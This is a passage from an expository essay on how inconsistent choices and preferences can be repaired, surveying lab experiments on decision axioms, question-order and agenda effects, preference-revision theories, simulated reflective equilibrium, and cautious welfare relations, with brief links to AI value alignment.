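| Independence | a choice that stays the same after mixing both gambles with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | choosing the gamble that is at least as likely to reach every prize level, and more likely for some | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

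In the remaining cases, people changed their choices between gambles but either dropped the axiom as well or still violated it.

The overall figure of 47% combines very different rates for the six axioms. People usually changed their gambles after giving two different answers to the same question, but they usually didn't after breaking independence or dominance. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, which lowers the overall figure. It would be 57% if the axioms were weighted equally.

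Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at the last, though this difference could be chance. In a version where deciding for oneself cost $1, people accepted more rules but revised only 51% of the resulting conflicts, compared with 63% in the main version. Nielsen and Rehbeck's explanation is that people were now willing to accept rules they considered mostly right, so a conflict with one of them was less of a reason to change anything.

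Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and compared each axiom with its reverse. If people change their gambles to fit the reverse as often as they do to fit the axiom, they may just be willing to go along with rules. People clearly favoured the real axiom in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

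For some of the other axioms, there isn't enough data to tell. For example, participants broke the reversed consistency axiom only seven times. The evidence on independence is better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. These participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its reverse in 31% as well.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected an average of 21% of their violations by changing their choices between gambles, compared with 7% for the axiom's reverse. This supports the original finding, but the effect is much smaller than in the laboratory, where the corresponding figures were 71% and 17%. Most online violations remained after reconsideration, even though this axiom is one of the two with the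 best support.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to correct violations of the harder axioms because they don't understand those axioms. That is plausible for independence and dominance, which the experiment explained using mixtures of gambles. But two results suggest that misunderstanding isn't the only reason. In the online test of independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their gambles in 36% of violations and dropped the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Vincent Eli, who trained and tested people on independence, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a third rule that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have expected.

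### Whether people break the axioms on purpose

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the design used by Nielsen and Rehbeck favoured the axioms, so they changed several parts of it.

| Feature | Benjamin and colleagues | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the axioms | never stated | "rules" | "choice assistants" |
| Check on pressure to agree | pairs of answers that already matched | the reverse of each axiom | revision open to people with no conflict |
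| Display of gambles | decision trees and charts | a list of prizes and their probabilities | prizes lined up by the random number that decides them |
| Choices open to revision | all conflicts, and some matching pairs | conflicts with an accepted axiom, one at a time | all choices that could break an axiom, grouped by axiom |
| Case made for the axiom | none | an explanation of how the choices broke it | a reminder of what it would have chosen |

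Sensible rules may look more attractive next to silly ones. Without the reversed axioms, the share of people accepting each axiom ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. A plain list of prizes can also hide a reason for breaking an axiom, as in this pair of gambles from the new experiment:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
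| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30, but gamble 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and gamble 2 only a 38% chance, so under the dominance axiom a person should choose gamble 1. But someone who takes gamble 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might prefer gamble 2.

When the experiment clearly showed how the prizes lined up, 52% of the 237 participants violated dominance at least once. Among another 112 people who saw only a list of prizes and probabilities, nobody did.

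Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ends up declining the axiom and still breaking it. They tested 237 people on four axioms, giving 948 cases. In 59% of cases the person never broke the axiom, and another 16% were ambiguous, such as when someone accepted an axiom but kept breaking it. Of the remaining quarter, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

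This is nearly the opposite of what Nielsen and Rehbeck found, and much of the difference comes from which people each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a violation only if they had accepted the axiom beforehand. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share dropped by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 91% to 63% for branch independence, and from about three quarters to just under half for both transitivity and consistency. The display mattered much less, as the intentional share was similar with the plain list for the three axioms that people still broke.

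Both ways of counting can skew the result. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the people most likely to reject an axiom, while Herweg and colleagues may count some people as rejecting an axiom when they don't. Only 29% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues classified as intentional involved a change of mind about the axiom. In the rest, the person had declined the axiom at the start and declined it again. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has little reason to let it choose for them. If that person then broke the rule by accident and didn't fix it, Herweg and colleagues would classify the violation as intentional. So the 70% figure is better evidence that the answer depends on the study's design than that most violations are deliberate.

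### Which choice gives way

Even when people agree that they should resolve an inconsistency in their choices, they still have to decide which choice to change. Of the six axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested, only dominance determines this, because it identifies the better gamble. The other five only require certain choices to be consistent with each other.

There is little evidence on which of their conflicting choices people give up. Nielsen and Rehbeck report how often people changed their gambles, but not which of the conflicting choices they changed, and say they didn't design the experiment to compare original and revised choices in detail. In the online version, people who wanted to follow independence had to pick one of the pairs of choices that satisfied it, but the article doesn't report which pairs they picked. Herweg and colleagues classify people by whether their final choices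 followed the axiom, which doesn't show which choice people changed either.

The numbers for cycles are also very small. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows that 32 of the 41 violations of transitivity came from choices between one gamble and different sums of money. For example, somebody might take $14.50 over the gamble but prefer the gamble to $15. Only nine violations were cycles among three gambles. People changed their choices in five of these, dropped transitivity in two and left the other two unresolved.

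The transitivity rule in this experiment also has a direction built into it, because it takes two of a person's choices as given and makes the third. Applied to the pooled choices between flats, it gives a different ranking for each pair of choices it starts from:

| Choices taken as given | Choice the rule makes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A |
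| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B |

These are the same three rankings that tied for the smallest repair when repairs were measured only by the number of arrows changed. Participants were free to change any of their choices, but the screen showed them which one conflicted with the rule. That may have encouraged them to change that choice and keep the others.

Benjamin and colleagues report that when students made conflicting choices in two formats and one choice was riskier, those who settled on one of the two kept the riskier one about 60% of the time. The students showed no tendency to side with the choice they had made in the simplest format, although one might expect that choice to be the clearest guide to what they wanted.

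One exception to the pull towards risk involved the axiom about turning down a safe investment. When students had chosen the riskier option after turning down the safe investment, but the safer option when the safe investment wasn't offered, they settled on the safer option in 33% of cases and the riskier one in 14%.

The general shift towards risk may reflect students correcting random slips rather than becoming bolder. A statistical model fitted by Benjamin and colleagues implies that most of them were quite tolerant of risk from the beginning. Random slips would then usually make their choices too cautious, and correcting the slips would look like a shift towards risk. But the model assumes that the students' true preferences satisfy expected utility theory, so it can't show that the revised choices reflect those preferences.

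For cycles, the paper reports how many students ranked the options but not which of their earlier comparisons the rankings reversed. Benjamin and colleagues also review some older experiments in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues, and later James Druckman, described risky options in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. The choices of people who saw both descriptions fell between those of the two groups that saw only one.

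If reconsideration revealed a single underlying ranking, people should reach the same answers each time they reconsidered. In the two sessions at Cornell, students' first answers matched across sessions 68.1% of the time and their revised answers 72.2%, where random answers would have matched about 49% of the time. Some disagreement is reasonable, because most students faced different amounts of money in the second session. But even among those who faced the same amounts, agreement was only slightly higher for revised answers (77.7%) than for first answers (72.5%).

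So reconsideration removed most of the cycles within each session but made people only slightly more likely to give the same answers a few weeks later. The person choosing between flats would probably agree to rank them after seeing the cycle, as the students did in 73% of cases. But these experiments give little basis for predicting which flat would come first, or whether it would still come first a month later.

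## How the order of questions and reflection changes the result

People usually reconsider their choices one comparison at a time, and the order can determine which ranking they end up with. A procedure is path-dependent if changing the order of the steps can change the final ranking, even with the same starting preferences and the same rule for each step.

The flats give a simple example. Take the three pairs in some order and settle each by the pooled majority, unless the answer already follows by transitivity from the earlier ones. With these majorities, the third answer always follows from the other two:

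| Questions asked | Answers | Inferred | Ranking | Choices contradicted, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C | 16 |
| B or C, then C or A | B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A | 12 |
| C or A, then A or B | C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B | 10 |

The first order ranks A above C, although the person chose C over A nine times out of ten. Every step followed the rule, but the comparison of C with A came last, when the other two answers already implied that A ranks above C. The table's three rankings are the ones that Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity rule could give, and here the order of the questions determines which one results.

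### Agendas

Voting theorists call this problem agenda control. Suppose a committee's majority preferences form the same cycle, and the committee votes between two options, then between the winner and the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with C and A makes B the final winner. The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

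The economist Charles Plott proposed a condition in 1973 that rules this out. Write c(S) for whatever a person chooses from a set of options S. Path independence requires that splitting a set into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole set:

> c(S ∪ T) = c(c(S) ∪ c(T))

No choice from the full set of flats can satisfy this condition if the person follows the pooled majority on each pair. Splitting off C first gives one answer and splitting off A first gives another:

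> c({A, B, C}) = c(c({A, B}) ∪ {C}) = c({A, C}) = {C}
>
> c({A, B, C}) = c(c({B, C}) ∪ {A}) = c({A, B}) = {A}

The condition is easier to satisfy if c may return several options. For example, a rule could return every flat that comes first in either the calm ranking or the hurried one. It returns B and C however one splits the full set, so the result no longer depends on the agenda, but the person still has to choose between them.

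### Questionnaires that never record a cycle

A sensible questionnaire saves questions by skipping any comparison whose answer follows from earlier answers. One common method adds options to a sorted list one at a time. It compares each new option with the middle option in the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This ranks a hundred options in at most 573 questions, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

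A questionnaire like this includes a comparison only when the earlier answers don't already imply its result, so no answer can create a cycle. The finished record is therefore consistent even if the person's preferences are full of contradictions, so its consistency is no evidence that the person is consistent.

The order of questions can distort the final ranking more when there are more than three options. If a person always gives the same answer to the same question, the rankings that some order of questions can produce are exactly the Hamiltonian paths through their preferences. Such a path includes every option once, and the person prefers each option to the next. The final ranking must have this form because the person must have compared each neighbouring pair directly, as no chain of other answers could have established the pair's order. Conversely, a questionnaire can produce any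 Hamiltonian path by asking about its neighbouring pairs first.

Many of these paths overturn far more preferences than a minimal repair does. Suppose a person's preferences match the ranking W, X, Y, Z except that they prefer Z to W. The only minimal repair is W, X, Y, Z, which overturns that one preference. But a questionnaire that asks about Y and Z, then Z and W, then W and X will stop after three answers with the ranking Y, Z, W, X. That ranking contradicts three of the person's six preferences, none of which the questionnaire asked about.

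Real answers vary, so the order usually shifts the odds instead of fixing the result. Suppose the person choosing between flats answers each question at most once, with the probabilities in the pooled record: 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 90% for C over A. The questionnaire asks the third question only if the first two answers leave it open. The chance that each flat comes first is then:

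| Order of questions | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| B or C, then C or A | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| C or A, then A or B | 7% | 19% | 74% |

Each flat is the most likely winner under one of the three orders. If the questionnaire always asked all three questions, the answers would form a cycle 39% of the time, revealing a conflict to settle. Asking a random sample of the implied questions would show roughly how often this happens, with little extra effort. Shuffling the questions would stop one order from favouring the same flat for everybody, but each person's ranking would still depend on the order they got.

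*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) favours aligning AI systems with stated axioms instead of observed behaviour, because people are better at defining rational axioms than at following them. Transitivity is one such axiom, and a questionnaire that skips comparisons implied by earlier answers always satisfies it. But all the rankings in the table of flats are transitive, so the axiom can't correct for the effect of question order.

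### Which comparison to surrender

A questionnaire that skips questions gives early answers priority over late ones, while formal theories of preference revision usually do the opposite. These theories build on work from 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM tradition its name. In AGM theories, someone who learns something that conflicts with their beliefs must accept the new information, end up with consistent beliefs and give up no more of the old ones than necessary.

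Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply these ideas to rankings. Their method starts with a ranking and some new preferences that the person must accept. It keeps old comparisons that don't form a cycle with the new preferences. The result may contain only what follows from the new preferences and the old ranking's direct comparisons, which are those between neighbours.

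These requirements often leave a choice. Suppose someone ranks the flats A, B, C and then says they prefer C to A. Keeping both A over B and B over C would create a cycle, so the person has to give up at least one of them. Haret and Wallner settle this with a second ranking, which orders the comparisons by how important they are to keep. If A over B matters more, the result is C, A, B. If B over C matters more, the result is B, C, A. If they matter equally, the person gives up both and keeps only C over A.

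With a longer list, the method works through the disputed comparisons from most to least important. It adds each one unless it would create a cycle, and it adds or rejects equally important comparisons together. For example, suppose someone ranks items 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst and then learns that 3 is better than 1. Item 4 stays at the bottom because the new preference doesn't affect it. If 1 over 2 matters more than 2 over 3, the method keeps 1 over 2, rejects 2 over 3 and returns 3, 1, 2, 4.

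Voting theorists use much the same procedure, called ranked pairs, which considers the largest majorities first. For the flats, it accepts C over A (9–1), then A over B (7–3), and rejects B over C (6–4), which gives the ranking C, A, B. The order in which the preferences are considered therefore depends on the data rather than the questioner. But the procedure assumes that a larger majority deserves more protection, which the choices alone can't establish.

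Even with importance fixed by the majorities, the result of a revision can depend on which preference arrives last. Suppose two of the three majority preferences have produced a ranking and the remaining one then arrives. A questionnaire that skips implied comparisons would never ask for it. Under Haret and Wallner's method the person has to accept it and give up the weaker of the other two:

| Last preference | Result if the questionnaire skips it | Result if the person must accept it |
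|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| A over B | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| B over C | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Revision never drops the nine-to-one preference for C over A in this example, so A never comes first. But whether B or C comes first depends on the order of the questions. Favoring the latest preference makes sense if the person has changed their mind, but not if they stated all three preferences on the same afternoon.

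Choosing the ranking closest to the old one often leaves a tie, so it cannot always replace a ranking of comparisons. Haret and Wallner show why in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C and we accept C over A. The rankings C, A, B and B, C, A each reverse two pairs, while C, B, A reverses all three. Any distance measure that is symmetric and ignores the names of the options puts the first two equally far from the old ranking, because renaming A as C, B as A and C as B turns the distance from A, B, C to B, C, A into the distance from C, A, B to A, B, C.

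The tied rankings also can't be summed up as a list of preferences, because the only preference they share, C over A, also fits C, B, A, the ranking that distance has just ruled out. Haret and Wallner prove that this problem affects every measure that meets those two conditions and two other mild ones. Choosing by closeness to the old ranking therefore can't always produce one new set of preferences, even an incomplete one. A ranking of comparisons can, but someone has to supply it. Haret and Wallner say they aim to make such choices coherent, not to say which is right.

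### Withdrawing a preference

To adopt a new preference, a person may have to withdraw an old one. Deleting only that preference doesn't work if other preferences still imply it. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan define a minimal contraction as deleting as few preferences as possible so that the rest no longer imply the unwanted one.

In their example, Alice ranks four fruits in the order apples, pears, oranges, bananas. She then hears that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. She has to delete her preference for apples over bananas, along with one link in each of the chains that run from apples to bananas through pears and through oranges. That makes three deletions, but she can choose them in several ways:

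| Deleted along with apples over bananas | Ranking after adding bananas over apples |
|---|---|
| pears over bananas, oranges over bananas | bananas, apples, pears, oranges |
| apples over pears, apples over oranges | pears, oranges, bananas, apples |
| apples over pears, oranges over bananas | pears, bananas, apples, oranges |

Alechina and colleagues describe the first two contractions, and the third is just as small. More generally, if k options lie between the two options in a complete ranking, there are k + 1 minimal contractions.

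Alechina and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the number of options and always deletes the links to the lower-ranked option. In Alice's case, this moves bananas from last place to first. A mirror-image algorithm that deleted the links from the higher-ranked option would be just as fast and just as minimal, but it would move apples from first place to last. Alice has said nothing that favours either algorithm.

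Order also matters when someone withdraws several preferences. Suppose Alice ranks only apples, pears and bananas, in that order, and wants to withdraw both apples over bananas and apples over pears. If she withdraws apples over bananas first, the algorithm also deletes pears over bananas, because that preference and apples over pears together imply apples over bananas. Withdrawing apples over pears then leaves her with no preferences. If she withdraws apples over pears first, her remaining preferences no longer imply apples over bananas, so she can withdraw that too and keep pears over bananas.

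Finding the smallest set of deletions that achieves both withdrawals at once avoids this loss, but Alechina and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. They give a fast method for a special case, essentially the one where the order of the withdrawals doesn't matter.

### Reflection without a fixed end

Many people would say that the final answer should be what the person would want after thinking everything through, not the output of any of these mechanical rules. On a popular view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what values are, something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them, better informed and more coherent, would want it.

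Someone with conflicting preferences has no coherent utility function that could be held fixed while they learn more. The idealisation has to produce one, and different ways of carrying it out may produce different ones. For example, a person might read a persuasive defence of selfishness before or after spending years looking after a sick parent, and whichever came first might change how they see the other. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum comment from 2013, raises the possibility that a person has several stable end points, depending on the order in which they consider arguments. It adds that they may have none, if their conclusions keep changing as they return to old arguments.

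Giving the idealised person all the facts may not settle their preferences. Facts can show that a flat is forty minutes from work, but not how much a short commute should count against a pleasant street. It is also unclear which experiences count as information. Suppose a machine that produces intense pleasure would convince almost anyone who used it that pleasure is all that matters. Someone who cares about other things may consider this a kind of brainwashing before using the machine, but would consider it a discovery afterwards.

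So somebody has to choose a way of idealising, and that choice raises the same problem. One option is to use the procedure the person favours now, but a person's views about how to reflect can conflict, just as their preferences about flats can. This option also gives authority over all the person's other preferences to a preference about procedures, without justification. And it treats their present view of reflection as beyond criticism, although they might abandon a procedure on learning that it would destroy something they love.

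Using the procedure that the idealised person would choose is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who that person is. Requiring the idealised person to endorse the procedure that produced them is a weak test, since a successfully brainwashed person would endorse the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't give a natural place to stop either. If ten copies of the person spend a thousand years reviewing each step, one can always ask what a hundred copies would say.

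Some people reply that the choice of procedure might hardly matter, because anyone who understood enough might reach much the same values by any reasonable route. This could be true, but it is a hope about how minds would behave under conditions nobody has observed. It also requires some prior idea of which routes are reasonable, since nobody expects brainwashing to lead to the same values.

A more modest reply is that partial agreement may be enough. Nearly all of a person's plausible idealised selves might reject torture even if they disagree about art, so they can rule out some choices as mistakes without agreeing on the best one. The person could also reflect in small steps, approving each one before taking it. For example, someone who is exhausted and frightened can reasonably leave a decision to their rested self. This works best for the early steps, which remove obvious obstacles to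 clear thinking. Later steps involve weighing desires against each other, and different sequences of approved steps could still lead to different results.

Others recommend betting on convergence, arguing that if the procedures don't converge, no outcome is better than another and the person loses nothing. That seems right for someone with few settled values, but a person with firm convictions could lose a great deal by letting a procedure revise them when its result depends on arbitrary details.

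### Simulated reflection

Philosophers' usual model of careful reflection is reflective equilibrium, which goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, a person starts with some commitments, looks for principles that systematise them, and adjusts both until they agree. The model was too vague to test until researchers recently wrote computer versions of it, which can be used to count how often reflection leads to different results.

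Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a set of sentences connected by valid arguments. Each state of the model consists of commitments, which are the sentences the person accepts, and a theory. The model scores a state by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory implies from few principles, and how faithful the commitments are to the ones the person started with:

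> score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The weights α add up to one. The simulation finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If several candidates tie, it picks one at random.

One of their examples shows how a random choice between tied options can decide the outcome. It has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. The person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent with one another, but no simple theory covers them all. A theory built on sentence 1 requires the person to reject 6, and one built on sentence 2 requires them to reject 4. The two end states have the same score, the highest possible, and a random choice at the first step determines which one the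 person reaches.

Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% of 500 runs with varied starting commitments ended in a state with the highest possible score, as did 88% of another 500 runs with varied weights. The process rarely ended below the highest score in these runs, but the percentages don't measure how often it led to different states, since several states can share that score.

Later simulations with the same model measured this using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. These results cover only full equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly the person's commitments. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. About 77% of these led to only one, while the other 23% could lead to several, depending on how the process broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point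 led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two starting points led to the same one in only 27% of those pairs.

Reflection still brought different starting points closer together. Starting commitments were compatible in 7% of pairs, and final commitments in 31%. A separate test tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. A typical set had 870 starting points that reached a full equilibrium, but only 22 different equilibria. Even so, each sentence was accepted in some of those equilibria and rejected in others.

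All these figures depend on how the researchers set up the model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compared four versions and found that their behaviour varied too much with the set-up to support general conclusions about how well they perform. The model also can't show an effect of question order, because the simulated person considers the whole topic at every step. Runs from the same start end differently only because of ties.

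Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which simulated people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which another case may differ from it and still fall under the principle. If an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the person may change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case, but can never reverse an earlier verdict.

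An invented example shows how order matters under these rules. Suppose the central case is YYYY, the tolerance is 25%, and the person finds NNYY intuitively acceptable and YYNN unacceptable. Both differ from the central case on half of their features. Suppose also that the person adjusts only the tolerance, and follows the principle when no permitted adjustment would help. If NNYY comes first, they raise the tolerance to 50% to accept it. They must then accept YYNN too, because lowering the tolerance would reverse the earlier verdict. If YYNN comes first, they reject it and must then reject NNYY, because raising the tolerance to accept NNYY would make YYNN acceptable too.

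Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who didn't talk to one another. When the ten started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They diverged less when they started with the same principle, but they still tended to diverge, and more so when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each conflict was another chance to make a different choice. Even when they saw the cases in the same order, small random differences in how they handled conflicts could lead them to different equilibria. Seeing the cases in different orders increased the divergence.

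The groups came close to agreement only when they shared almost everything, including the starting principle, the order of cases and the usual way of handling a conflict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter banned reversing verdicts to guarantee that everyone would reach an equilibrium. The ban probably makes order matter more than it would for real people, who can go back to an early case and change their minds. Allowing reversals might reduce the influence of the early cases, but some people might then never settle on a principle.

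## Responses that do not choose a single repair

If an agent applies one repair to inconsistent choices, somebody can ask why it used that one. The agent could try to avoid the question by not committing to a single repair. It could keep only the comparisons that look safe, combine the rankings from several repairs, or pick options at random with carefully chosen odds. Each approach has drawbacks for an agent that has to act.

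### Unambiguous choice

The best-known cautious approach is the welfare standard that Bernheim and Rangel set out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). It ranks x above y, written x P* y, on one condition:

> x P* y if the person never picks y from a menu that also contains x

Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, add the condition that the person must sometimes pick x when y is available. Without it, two options that the person never picks would each rank above the other. If the analyst keeps a choice from a menu, P* ranks nothing else in that menu above the chosen option. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this property ranks only some of the pairs that P* ranks.

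They also prove that P* contains no cycles if the record covers every menu. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. The person must have picked one option from the menu of all three, but P* would rank another option on that menu above it, which the definition of P* rules out.

The proof needs that three-option menu. If the record contains only one choice from each pair, and those choices form a cycle, P* reproduces the cycle. Adding one choice from the full menu breaks the cycle, but which option comes first then depends heavily on that single choice. If the person picks A, P* no longer ranks C above A. It still ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked relative to each other.

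In the pooled record of the flats, P* is empty, because the person gave each of the six possible answers at least once. They chose C over A nine times out of ten, but the tenth choice leaves the pair unranked. More data makes this worse, because once a pair has conflicting answers, no further answer can restore its ranking. Someone with a 10% chance of slipping on each answer has about a 65% chance of slipping at least once in ten answers.

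One could relax the standard and keep any majority above some threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold:

| Smallest majority that counts as safe | Majorities kept | Result for the flats |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | all three | a cycle |
| 70% | C over A, A over B | C, A, B |
| 80% or 90% | C over A | C above A, with B unranked |
| 95% | none | nothing ranked |

The 70% threshold doesn't leave the comparison between B and C open, because C over A and A over B together imply C over B, against the person's 6–4 majority for B. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proves the general point for cycles of ethical principles. At least two comparisons in a cycle have to stay open, because if only one does, the others imply an answer to it. A cautious ranking of the flats can therefore keep at most one of the three majorities.

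### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, uses third options to decide which comparisons to trust. The method starts from a preference relation that covers every pair, with ties allowed. Write x ≽ y if the person's choices put x at least as high as y. The transitive core then puts x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

> if z ≽ x, then z ≽ y
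>
> if y ≽ z, then x ≽ z

Nishimura's rule ranks x at least as high as y only if anything that matches or beats x also matches or beats y, and x matches or beats anything that y does. Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One axiom forbids ranking x above y unless the person's choices do, and another keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle.

The transitive core can rank options even when a person is indifferent between them. Suppose a coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because the difference is too small to taste, but prefers three lumps to one. The transitive core ranks three above two and two above one. It ranks two above one because three lumps beat one but only tie with two. Nishimura shows that this works generally for people who can't detect small differences, provided the options differ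 enough overall. Gustafsson's coffee drinker has a strict cycle instead of ties, and in that case the transitive core ranks none of the options.

The transitive core can also discard many preferences. If a person's only departure from the ranking W, X, Y, Z is preferring Z to W, the minimal repair keeps five of the six preferences, but the transitive core keeps only X over Y, because every other comparison belongs to a three-cycle.

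For the flats, the transitive core's result depends on how we interpret a mixed record of choices. If the majority choice in each pair counts as a strict preference, the three flats form a cycle and the transitive core leaves them all unranked. Nishimura instead suggests treating a pair as tied if the person sometimes chose one option and sometimes the other. All three flats then tie, and because these ties are transitive, the transitive core ranks the flats as equally good. If they are equally good, a £10 cut in one flat's rent should make that flat the best choice, but if they are merely unranked, it need not.

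### Contradicting a repair

One might expect a cautious relation to be a less complete version of whatever a good repair would return. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example where it contradicts their repair, the swaps preference. The example has a parameter α, and setting it to 0.1 gives these ten choices:

| Menu | Option picked | Times |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 4 |
| y, z | y | 4 |
| x, y, z | y | 1 |
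| x, z | z | 1 |

Under the ranking x, y, z, the person passes over a better option twice, once in each of the last two rows. Under the next best ranking, y, z, x, this happens four times. So the swaps preference is x, y, z.

The unambiguous relation puts z above x, because the person never picked x when z was available. It also puts y above z, so y is the only option with nothing above it. The transitive core treats the person's choices between x and y as a tie, because the person picked each at least once when the other was available. It then puts y above x, because z beats x but loses to y. Both cautious relations therefore rank something above x, which the repair ranks best.

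Apesteguia and Ballester point out that neither relation uses frequencies, and that P* looks only at menus containing both options. Four choices of x over y and four of y over z seem like good indirect evidence that x is better than z. But the frequencies here don't measure how reliably the person answers, because the person made the same choice every time a given menu appeared. They measure only how often each menu came up. In the general example, the first two menus each make up (1 − 2α)/2 of the record and the other two each make up α:

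> errors under x, y, z: 2α
>
> errors under y, z, x: (1 − 2α)/2

The two are equal when α is 1/6. If all four menus came up equally often, α would be 1/4 and the swaps preference would be y, z, x, which agrees with every comparison the cautious relations make. So the disagreement in this example comes from an uneven set of questions, and I don't think it counts much against the cautious relations.

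### How much is left open in practice

Bouacida and Martin used two datasets to measure how many options the two relations do not rule out. The first came from an experiment in which 102 students chose between payment plans, each worth €48 but with different schedules. Each student made 22 choices, one from every menu that could be made from each of two sets of four plans. The second dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. The table includes only people whose choices revealed conflicting preferences.

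| | Students | Households |
|---|---|---|
| People with conflicts | 54 of 102 | all 1,193 |
| Pairs ranked by unambiguous choice | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left per menu, unambiguous choice | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

The students' menus had about 2.5 options on average, so the relations narrowed them down considerably. Unambiguous choice ranked all but one pair for about half of the inconsistent students, though it ranked half of the pairs or fewer for 9%. In the grocery data, the transitive core never contained a cycle, but the unambiguous choice relation did for 19% of households, which can happen because shoppers don't face every possible menu.

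Bouacida and Martin use a stricter version of the transitive core that drops any pair with choices in both directions. Their version ranks nothing in the example with x, y and z.

These results are encouraging, but neither dataset tests the problem that arose with the flats, where ten answers to the same question emptied the relation. The students saw each menu only once. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, reaches a much gloomier theoretical result about a closely related relation. When economists use that relation to compare ways of distributing goods among many people, a small amount of variation across contexts can make every distribution Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would count as better for one person without being worse for another.

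For gambles, a cautious relation can also be required to satisfy independence. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, define the rational core as the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and meets a consistency condition with the original preferences. In the Allais problem, it can't contain either of the usual choices, because under independence each one implies the opposite of the other. The rational core therefore avoids choosing between the two repairs, but it leaves both pairs of gambles unranked.

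An agent still has to decide what to do when the relation leaves its options unranked. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose randomly, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but accepts that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it might be worse than any of the unranked options. For example, an assistant that can't rank three flats might let all of them go, and the person might like that less than getting any of the three.

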